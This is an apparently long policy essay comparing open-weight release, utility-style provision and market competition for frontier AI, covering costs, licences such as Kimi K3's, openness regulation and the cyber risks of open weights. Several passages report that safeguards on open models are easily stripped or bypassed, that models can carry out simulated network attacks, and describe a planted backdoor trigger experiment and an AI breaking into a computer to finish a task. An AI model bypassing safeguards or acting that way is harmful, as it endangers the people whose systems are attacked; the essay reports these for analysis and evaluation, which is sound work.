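# Open release, utility-style provision and market competition as ways to organise frontier AI

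## What is being organised: the layers, the costs and the three tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The building and selling of such models can be organised in at least three ways. Developers can publish them for anyone to run, which is open release. The state can regulate AI, or supply it, much as it does electricity and telephones. Or rival firms can sell access in a market. These are ideal types, and most real cases mix them.

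During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access, usually through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label, since the developer must also publish the code and the information about data that people need to study, change and share the model freely. There are many degrees of openness in between.

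### The AI stack

Models sit in the middle of a supply chain that people in the industry call the AI stack. Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Their example is a person who asks ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT is the application. It passes the request to a model, at that time GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on chips that Nvidia had designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made. (The joke, they report, was not funny.)

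The chip layer has the fewest suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models, TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines for the smallest chips. Narechania and Sitaraman collected estimates of Nvidia's share ranging from 80 to 95 percent, but those date from 2023. Google has long designed its own AI chips and now sells systems built on them.

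Above the chips are the data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out. The three largest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, together account for roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that some leading developers mainly rent their computing capacity rather than own it. It estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

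Those five companies tracked by Epoch AI (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) also make up most of the American frontier at the model layer. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Mistral in France, publish open-weight models. Narechania and Sitaraman include data in this layer, along with access to models through an API or by download from a public hub. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, instead treats data as a separate layer, because a government that cannot afford chips may still be able to pay for good datasets.

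Most people use AI through applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and software for hospitals and law firms. These applications have many suppliers, but most depend on somebody else's model. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly rewrites when OpenAI changed how software connected to its GPT-3.5 model.

Narechania and Sitaraman argued that this structure was stable enough to regulate even while the technology changed fast. Two years later, the same companies lead in chips and cloud, which supports their argument. But the boundaries between layers have moved. Google works at all four layers, and Anthropic, which until recently only rented its computing, plans to set up its own data centres, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

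### Large fixed costs, then a smaller cost per answer

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. Training is the clearest case, because a model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Inference costs money each time the model produces an answer. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of one answer and q the number of answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. Data centres are only partly a fixed cost. A company must build them before it can sell anything, but it eventually needs more of them as its users increase.

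*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October forecasts of the four biggest spenders and puts their 2026 capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment, at $720 to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Not all of it is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The spending is heavy enough that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning that after paying for equipment and buildings, they had less cash coming in than going out.

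How long the equipment lasts matters as much as what it costs. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Most of the money therefore buys equipment that Google must replace within a decade, unlike a dam or a railway line.

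Anthropic's finances show how the fixed cost of training and the running cost of inference combine for a model developer. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Inference cost less than training but still took 60% of revenue, and the remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the training cost. At the same margin, Anthropic would have needed more than $10 billion in revenue to pay for that year's training alone.

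Sales then grew very quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The company took in more than two dollars for each dollar of computing, up from less than 70 cents two quarters earlier. This is roughly what the formula predicts when q rises faster than F. Better use of the hardware probably helped too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, which implies that each unit of computing did almost 1.8 times as much of that work.

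OpenAI's finances look weaker. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the level of a year earlier according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, also gives the second-quarter figures, which were $6.7 billion of revenue and a $10.1 billion loss. On that basis, OpenAI spent about $2.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and about $2.10 in the third, although its loss still grew. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its revenue includes what its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the true gap in revenue is smaller than it looks.

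Developers also commit to fixed costs years ahead. Tully finds seven contracts for computing capacity in Anthropic's filing, worth $630 billion in all, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer in that position badly needs volume, which affects all three arrangements. The need for volume gives a closed developer a reason not to hand its weights to rivals, pushes competitors to cut prices, and raises the natural monopoly question of whether one large provider could serve everyone more cheaply than several.

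### Three separate questions

Open release, utility-style provision and competition concern different things, so a country doesn't have to choose just one, though people often discuss them as if it did. Open release is about what the developer publishes, utility-style provision is about who owns or regulates the system, and competition is about how many rivals there are. A country can settle any one of these questions and still have the other two to decide.

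| Case | Publication | Ownership and regulation | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | Private company | Several |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open weights | Private company | Several |
| Models from the Allen Institute for AI (United States) | Open source | Private non-profit | Several |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Open source | Public institutions | Several |
| A regulated monopoly (hypothetical) | Closed | Private company with legal duties on price and service | None |
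| A single international project (hypothetical) | Open or closed | Several governments | None |

Claude and Kimi K3.1 Pro differ only in the publication column. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre built Apertus, which is open like the Allen Institute's models but differs from them in who is in charge. Apertus is not a frontier model in the strict sense, since its capabilities are well below those of the leading private models, and this limits what it can show about whether the public route works.

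The ownership column covers several options that are easy to confuse. Utility regulation keeps the provider in private ownership but gives it special legal duties, such as charging fair prices and treating customers equally. A public option is a service that the state supplies alongside private ones and that people can choose not to use. Under public ownership, the state owns all or part of the company or project that builds the models. A government could adopt any of these while several firms compete, and it could require or forbid publication.

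The answers can also differ from layer to layer. *Public AI* argues that most state-backed projects will keep depending on commercial chips and clouds, while data and models are easier to make public. It proposes treating "publicness" as a gradient with six levels, from a commercial service with some public features to a fully public stack. Narechania and Sitaraman apply the same reasoning to open models, arguing that a free download does not reduce the power of the companies that supply the chips and the cloud, and that anyone who wants to run the model at scale still has to pay them.

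*A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, an earlier paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, lists four strategies: proprietary private, open-source private, hybrid private and public, and publicly directed. The hybrid category mostly covers technical standards, some voluntary and some backed by government. The publicly directed category mostly covers compulsory licensing, in which the state makes a company share its technology for a fee. This list works well enough for a firm deciding how to sell a product, but it has no obvious place for Apertus, where nobody forced a private owner to share anything, and it leaves out the number of competitors. ICLE holds that no single strategy is best everywhere, but adds at the end that policymakers should perhaps presume fully public models inappropriate until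 strong evidence shows otherwise. Whether public projects should carry that burden of proof is part of the dispute, so it is better not to build an answer into the categories.

### Safety, access and concentration

Three tests allow a comparison between arrangements that otherwise have little in common.

Safety means fewer accidents and less misuse. In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended, for instance by breaking into a computer to complete its task. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm. A remedy for one may do little for the other. Screening customers, for example, makes misuse harder but does not stop a badly trained model from making a dangerous mistake for an honest customer.

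Access covers who can use AI, at what price and on what terms. Price alone is a poor guide to it. An open-weight model is free to download, but a school may lack the hardware to run it. A closed model may have a low monthly price, but its developer may block whole countries or reserve the right to withdraw a version that a customer's business relies on. Users don't always choose the cheaper model, either. Brookings cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open models were often cheaper and increasingly close in performance.

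Concentration is about how few actors hold control. Economists have standard measures for market share, but counting the firms at one layer can mislead, because ten model developers that all rent from the same three cloud providers are less independent than ten that do not. Governments count as actors too, so a state that owned the only frontier developer would have replaced a private monopoly with a public one.

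An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on another. A regulated monopoly with a duty to serve every customer at a fair price might do very well on access but would do as badly as possible on concentration.

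## What open release means and who pays for it

A developer can open a model a little or almost completely, and most of the models that people call open sit somewhere in between.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access through an app or API | Send requests, on terms the developer can change | Claude |
| Weights, under a licence with special conditions | Run and alter the model within those conditions | Kimi K3, Llama 3 |
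| Weights, under a standard permissive licence | Run, alter and sell it almost freely | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Weights, code and detailed information about the data | Study how the developer built it | Apertus |
| All of that and the training data itself | Try to rebuild it from scratch | Boltz-1, a biology model from MIT |

People usually define "open source" using the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that began with ordinary software. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer has to publish only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the data itself, a compromise that people still dispute. Some argue that the data serves as source code because the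 weights encode statistical patterns taken from it. Others point out that a developer often can't publish its data without breaching privacy or copyright.

Even with that concession, the best-known releases fall short. Neither the OSI nor the European Union recognises Meta's Llama 2 as open source. The model is free only for companies with fewer than 700 million users, and nobody may use its outputs to train another language model (Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the data. Critics call marketing such models as open source "open-washing". Without the data, researchers who have the weights can observe what a model does but cannot verify its developer's safety claims (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

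### The Kimi licence

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and published the model's weights in early November 2026. The model builds on Kimi K3, which came out in July under a licence that is hard to classify.

Anyone may download K3, alter it and build commercial products on it. However, a business that sells access to the running model ("Model as a Service" in the licence) needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares this with the terms of the earlier K2, which only required very large users to display the model's name.

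The threshold applies to a company's total revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of Chinese licences, gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access and owes Moonshot nothing, while a large cloud company that has only just begun to host K3 may need an agreement immediately. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. That seems less true in China, where SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

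K3 is not open source by the OSI's definition, because a large host has to ask permission. Moonshot AI calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* uses the same term for the newer model.

For a bank or hospital with its own servers, K3 is about as open as it needs to be. The exception matters more for everyone else, because most of them will use K3 through a host, and hosts are the businesses that Moonshot can charge. Few can run the model themselves. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum cost of running them at 2 million yuan. There are precedents in software, where MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp changed their licences after cloud companies began selling hosted versions of their free products.

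### What a firm gains by publishing

The argument that open models can last without public money has three premises: firms gain from publishing them, the gains cover the cost of training, and the gains will still cover it as training gets more expensive. There is good evidence that firms gain something from publishing.

One gain from open release is that other companies can run the model on their own computers. Moonshot launched K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026. Within 48 hours, requests had nearly reached the capacity of its computers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3全面开源*, and on 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. On 27 July it published the weights, so hosts with their own chips could serve customers Moonshot had been turning away. In Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan describes this as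 unlocking computing capacity that others have paid for.

The July shortage can't explain the decision to publish, because Moonshot had already promised the weights at launch. But capacity had been tight for months. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that after an earlier release, some customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. American export controls also limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. The motive to publish would probably weaken if the shortage ended, because a developer with spare capacity loses sales when other companies host its model, while one that is already at capacity loses little.

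Publishing also hurts rivals, since it is hard to charge a high price for a closed model when a similar one is free to download. Companies that earn money elsewhere in the AI stack may welcome that, because cheap models increase demand for products such as Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud. Both companies signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early. 张 counted 133 signatories within days and noted that Anthropic was not among them. But self-interest doesn't explain the whole list, because OpenAI and Google also signed, and both keep their best models closed.

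Open release also helps a lesser-known developer build its reputation by getting its work into other companies' products. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own agent. But a firm can earn some of this goodwill without giving away its best work. Foster found that OpenAI and Google had openly released only lightweight models, and xAI an old one.

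The last motive belongs to governments. Widely used Chinese models spread Chinese influence, and President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In October, however, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so weights already on the internet would stay outside the controls. Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports than for others, but a developer might still need permission to publish its next model, which would let the state stop a release it disliked.

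### Whether the gains cover the cost

The evidence on who pays is much thinner. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and contracts over a year, passed $100 million in March 2026 and $200 million by July. In May it raised $2 billion from investors, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Investors have therefore paid for much of what Moonshot has given away so far.

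The licence is an attempt to change that. Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from K3 services, according to the Reuters report summarised in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in August. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始"海外收租"了* reports that some smaller cloud companies have already signed similar deals. These deals appeal to Moonshot because the host pays for the computing. But at a 30 percent share, hosts would have to sell about $6.7 billion of K3 services before Moonshot's royalties matched the $2 billion it raised in May.

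Other Chinese developers attach no such conditions and charge for service instead. Zhipu publishes its main models under the MIT licence, a standard permissive one, and had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025. Almost three-quarters of that came from installing models on customers' own machines. When it raised its API prices by 83 percent in early 2026, usage grew by 400 percent. In August, DeepSeek published new V4-Pro weights under the same licence and announced the same day that its peak price for output would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

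Customers can get DeepSeek's models from other hosts, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that those hosts could not match its running costs. If he is right, a developer can give away the weights and still keep an advantage in serving them, although Huxiu notes that the August price rise left outside hosts more room to compete. Open models can bring in substantial revenue for these companies, but none of the figures shows that it covers training costs.

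### Whether the gains last

Training costs are rising, and a firm that published last year's model has no obligation to publish the next. Meta did more than any other company to popularise open weights when it released Llama in 2023. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 report that Llama 4 would be the last of the family and that Meta was turning towards closed models. Meta still signed the July letter defending open weights.

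Alibaba has changed its release terms more often. Its first Qwen models in 2023 required large companies to apply for permission. It later moved many models to Apache 2.0, another standard permissive licence, to attract developers. In 2026 it put conditions on its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, while leaving the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. Hosting companies and makers of coding or office assistants needed an agreement to use the flagship if their total revenue exceeded $50 million. In August Alibaba dropped the revenue threshold for an experimental preview of the next generation, so any company in those two businesses had to ask first. It launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

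MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has instead relaxed its terms. It barred all unapproved commercial use of its M2.7 model in April 2026, but two months later it made the next version free for products earning up to $20 million a year, with a notice and a credit. Restrictive terms put a developer at a disadvantage when a similar model is available under the MIT licence, so as long as a few strong developers keep publishing on easy terms, the others have a reason to follow. The supply of open models therefore depends on a handful of firms, any of which could stop publishing them.

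None of this proves that open models need public money, but the premise about rising costs is the weakest of the three. Alibaba and Meta both became less open with their top models, which cost the most to train and can earn the most if kept closed.

### The case for public institutions

Tan and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in July 2025, argue that private generosity was never going to be enough. Volunteers could improve Linux on an ordinary computer, but a large AI model needs expensive hardware both for training and for every answer afterwards, and the feedback that would improve it stays with whichever company hosts it. They compare an open model to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find one without hiring a guide.

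They propose public funding for training, data and hosting, with institutions such as universities and national laboratories accountable for the results. They answer the objection that the market already provides cheap access by noting that companies can withdraw it, as Alibaba did with a free coding service in April 2026. They also argue that regulation isn't enough, because rules can restrain bad conduct but don't build anything. They accept that public technology projects are often slow and badly run, but point to GPS and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as exceptions.

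Their download figures are mixed. In January 2026 a small Llama model had 6 million monthly downloads on the main public hub, against 170,000 for a comparable model from the Allen Institute for AI. The big exception was LAION, a non-profit that trained on public supercomputers and whose audio model had 14 million. This is decent evidence that public computing can support widely used specialist models, but little evidence about frontier models. They call the quality of Europe's largest open project so far "unremarkable" beside models such as Qwen and Kimi. They also say extra public investment is "very unlikely to hurt", which ignores what else the money could buy.

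The paper mentions that a public good can also be funded through dues, like those shipowners once paid for lighthouses. Moonshot's royalty is somewhat similar, except that a private company collects it and decides who must pay.

### Rewarding openness by law

Governments can also favour open models without funding them. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but not if the developer makes money from them. Which models benefit therefore depends on how the law defines "open". K3 would probably not qualify for such an exemption, since Moonshot charges large hosts.

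Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model openness regulation as a game in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A regulator sets an openness threshold between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (fully open) and a penalty for any model below it. A developer and a specialist firm bargain over how to split future revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in adapting it. More openness lowers the specialist's cost of adapting the model but shifts the cost of running it from the developer to the specialist. By being more open, the developer gives up revenue in return for reputation.

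Suppose the two firms together earn R, and the developer's share of that would be d if the model stayed closed. Let a be the model's initial performance, which in this game also sets the cost of a full release. Let e be the reputational gain from opening and h the hosting cost saved, both as fractions of R. Holding R fixed, the developer complies only if

p > t × (dR + a − eR − hR).

The bracketed term is the developer's net cost of full openness, which is lost revenue plus the cost of release, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on hosting. If R = 1, a = 1, d = 0.5, e = 0.15 and h = 0.01, and the threshold is halfway along the scale, the penalty has to exceed 0.67, or two-thirds of what the two firms earn together. The exact number means little, but the example shows why a modest fine may not be enough to make a developer open a valuable model.

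Without regulation, developers in the game tend to close their models as performance rises, which fits what Alibaba did. A well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off when the model is weak, because the specialist improves a model that would otherwise have stayed closed and barely changed. When the model is strong, a rule can at best shift income from the developer to the specialist. If the rule's threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If both are too high, it withdraws the model.

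The game has only one developer, so it can't capture the kind of pressure from rivals that seems to have influenced MiniMax. It assumes that openness is good and leaves out safety, as the authors acknowledge. It also assumes that a developer can't charge for what it has released openly, but Moonshot's deals with hosts suggest that it can.

### Small open copies of closed models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to get some of the research benefits of openness without requiring laboratories to give up their main products. Every laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The laboratory would train it on the same data and use distillation, a technique that trains one model to imitate another,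 to make it behave like the larger model. Outside researchers could then look for flaws and develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory could apply what they learned to the original.

OpenAI and Google already publish small models by choice. But an analog must be closely related to a particular closed model, so that findings about one may hold for the other.

The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. That looks too low. For a model the size of K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the rule would require an analog with 14 to 140 billion parameters. If the data stays the same, training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, which suggests a cost nearer to 0.5 to 5 percent of the original. The paper argues that an analog can share the larger model's data preparation and infrastructure,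 but this saves little on computing, which makes up nearly all of the $93,000. Even the higher cost might be reasonable for a laboratory to pay.

It is harder to know whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. In one experiment cited in the paper, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in small models. They worked out a correction on a model with half a billion parameters and transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to under 5. Another team moved similar corrections from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion. The largest difference in size between models in these transfers was eightfold, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. The paper concedes that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models, in which case an analog would give no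 warning of it.

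## Whether open release makes AI more dangerous

The safety argument against publishing a frontier model's weights rests on four claims: the developer cannot undo the release, other people can remove the safeguards, the model adds real marginal risk (danger beyond what existing tools make possible), and attackers gain more from it than defenders do. The first two are true of almost any open-weight model, including harmless ones, so they can't justify a restriction by themselves. Most of the dispute is about the other two, and in 2026 it has mainly concerned hacking, where the measurements are best.

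### A release is permanent

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it, ban a customer or add a filter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Anyone can copy the model, pass it on and run it on a private machine that nobody monitors.

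A model doesn't become less capable when a better one appears. If it could break into a hospital's software in 2026 and the hospital never updates that software, it can still do so in 2030. This counts against the objection that a permanent release might have only a temporary effect because this year's best model will look weak next year. Another objection is that thieves can copy closed weights too, but theft is only a possibility, while publication makes the weights available for certain.

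Permanence supports a delay more readily than a ban. Suppose that each month of earlier release is worth b, and that m months of further testing have a probability p of exposing a danger that would have caused harm H. Waiting pays if

p × H > m × b.

A short delay passes this test even when p is quite small. Longer delays are harder to justify, because each extra month has as large a downside as the last and probably reveals less.

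In August 2026, Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, briefly delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Although evaluators can measure what a model can do in two weeks, developers need much longer to fix the software it can attack.

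### Outsiders can remove the safeguards

Developers of closed models watch for suspicious requests, block some of them automatically and ban repeat offenders. These measures require control over access, so publishing a model's weights leaves mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

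Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen report. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Zhipu. However, government testers with no product to sell found something similar in Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. (CAISI is the American counterpart of AISI.)

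The best reply from supporters of openness is that closed models' safeguards also fail, so the difference is one of degree. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once after discovering it. Nobody can do that for copies of an open model. A safeguard for open weights therefore has to be part of the model and keep working after a hostile user alters it.

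### Dangerous compared with what?

Many early warnings about open models described something harmful that a model could do, without asking whether a search engine already made it possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for answering that question. An analyst should:

1. specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how;
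2. establish how serious the risk already is without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that few of the studies had shown any marginal risk. They also worked through two examples of their own. In the first, they found that open image models had clearly made it easier to produce sexual images of people without their consent. In the second, they judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, partly because they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

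The framework has held up better than that second judgement. The joint US–UK assessment simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026, reached step 11. K3 reached step 17 the following month, and the most capable American closed models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was designed so that an attack could succeed, so we can infer little from these results about attacks on a well-protected bank, but rather more about attacks on a small firm with poor security.

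AISI has since built harder simulations with stronger defences. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three of these simulations. No open-weight model had previously reached that level. Neither Moonshot's model nor Anthropic's completed the hardest simulation.

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers can choose a convenient one. Moonshot defends releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models' safeguards may prevent a criminal from using them for an attack, so the better comparison is with other open-weight models. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent and K3.1 Pro 81 percent. K3.1 Pro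 added little on that test to what anyone could already download, but it added a good deal on AISI's simulations.

Marginal risk has another weakness as a guide to policy. Each release may add only a little risk, so every developer can truthfully say that its model makes hardly any difference, while the total risk grows quickly. A regulator who assesses releases one at a time would miss the cumulative increase.

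### Whether the harm has arrived

One objection to the view that open models with strong hacking skills are very dangerous is that there should be victims by now. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the most careful version of this objection. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking ability. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the Mythos weights had become public by accident. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of hacking ability, and there was little public evidence that much had changed in the month or more since its weights were released.

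A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert still mostly stood by the argument but was "nervous" about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the industry works with software.

October's disclosures are weak evidence either way, because the person who finds and reports a flaw is often a defender, and people also use closed models to find flaws. A count of successful break-ins in which the attacker used an open-weight model would be better evidence. Some individual cases may qualify. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions research by the security company Dream, which found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use these tools, but not that they would have failed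 without them. So far the evidence fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than it fits a sudden disaster, though it covers only a few months.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers. How long that advantage lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The usual way to measure the lag is to score many models on one scale and find when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

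The scores are less exact than the dates. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, scored about 152 on the index, with a range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag looks longer for hacking alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies the same method to a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model that October, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models by then had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

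AISI's July estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It came from AISI's own tests, which included 70 short tasks and the simulated network attack. The lag was shorter on the short tasks. Keeping a long attack going may be harder for models than using any one skill, but AISI had fewer long tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

The two cyber estimates are closer than they look because they measure the lag at different dates. Epoch AI counted back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August. Counting back from the release gives a lag of roughly four to six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect with a different general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind its nearest closed equivalent when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The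 lag grew because the second measurement was taken 29 days later.

All of these methods measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer will have had the model for some time before then. The lag behind laboratories' internal models is therefore longer, by an unknown amount.

### What defenders can do in the window

Suppose a laboratory builds a model with a new hacking ability and gives it only to selected defenders. If open-weight models trail by L months, and a repair takes R months to get from discovery to users' machines, the defenders have about L − R months to find flaws. If repairs take two months, the defenders have four and a half months with a lag of six and a half, but only two with a lag of four.

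Claude Mythos Preview is the closest real case. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | None |
| August | Zhipu publishes GLM-5.3's weights; Epoch AI later scores it slightly below Mythos Preview | Under five months |
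| October to November | A lag of six to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent | Six to seven months |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights; AISI later finds it comparable to Mythos 5, the June model | Almost seven months |

So the window closed after less than five months if GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent, as Fasano and colleagues believe, and after almost seven if it doesn't.

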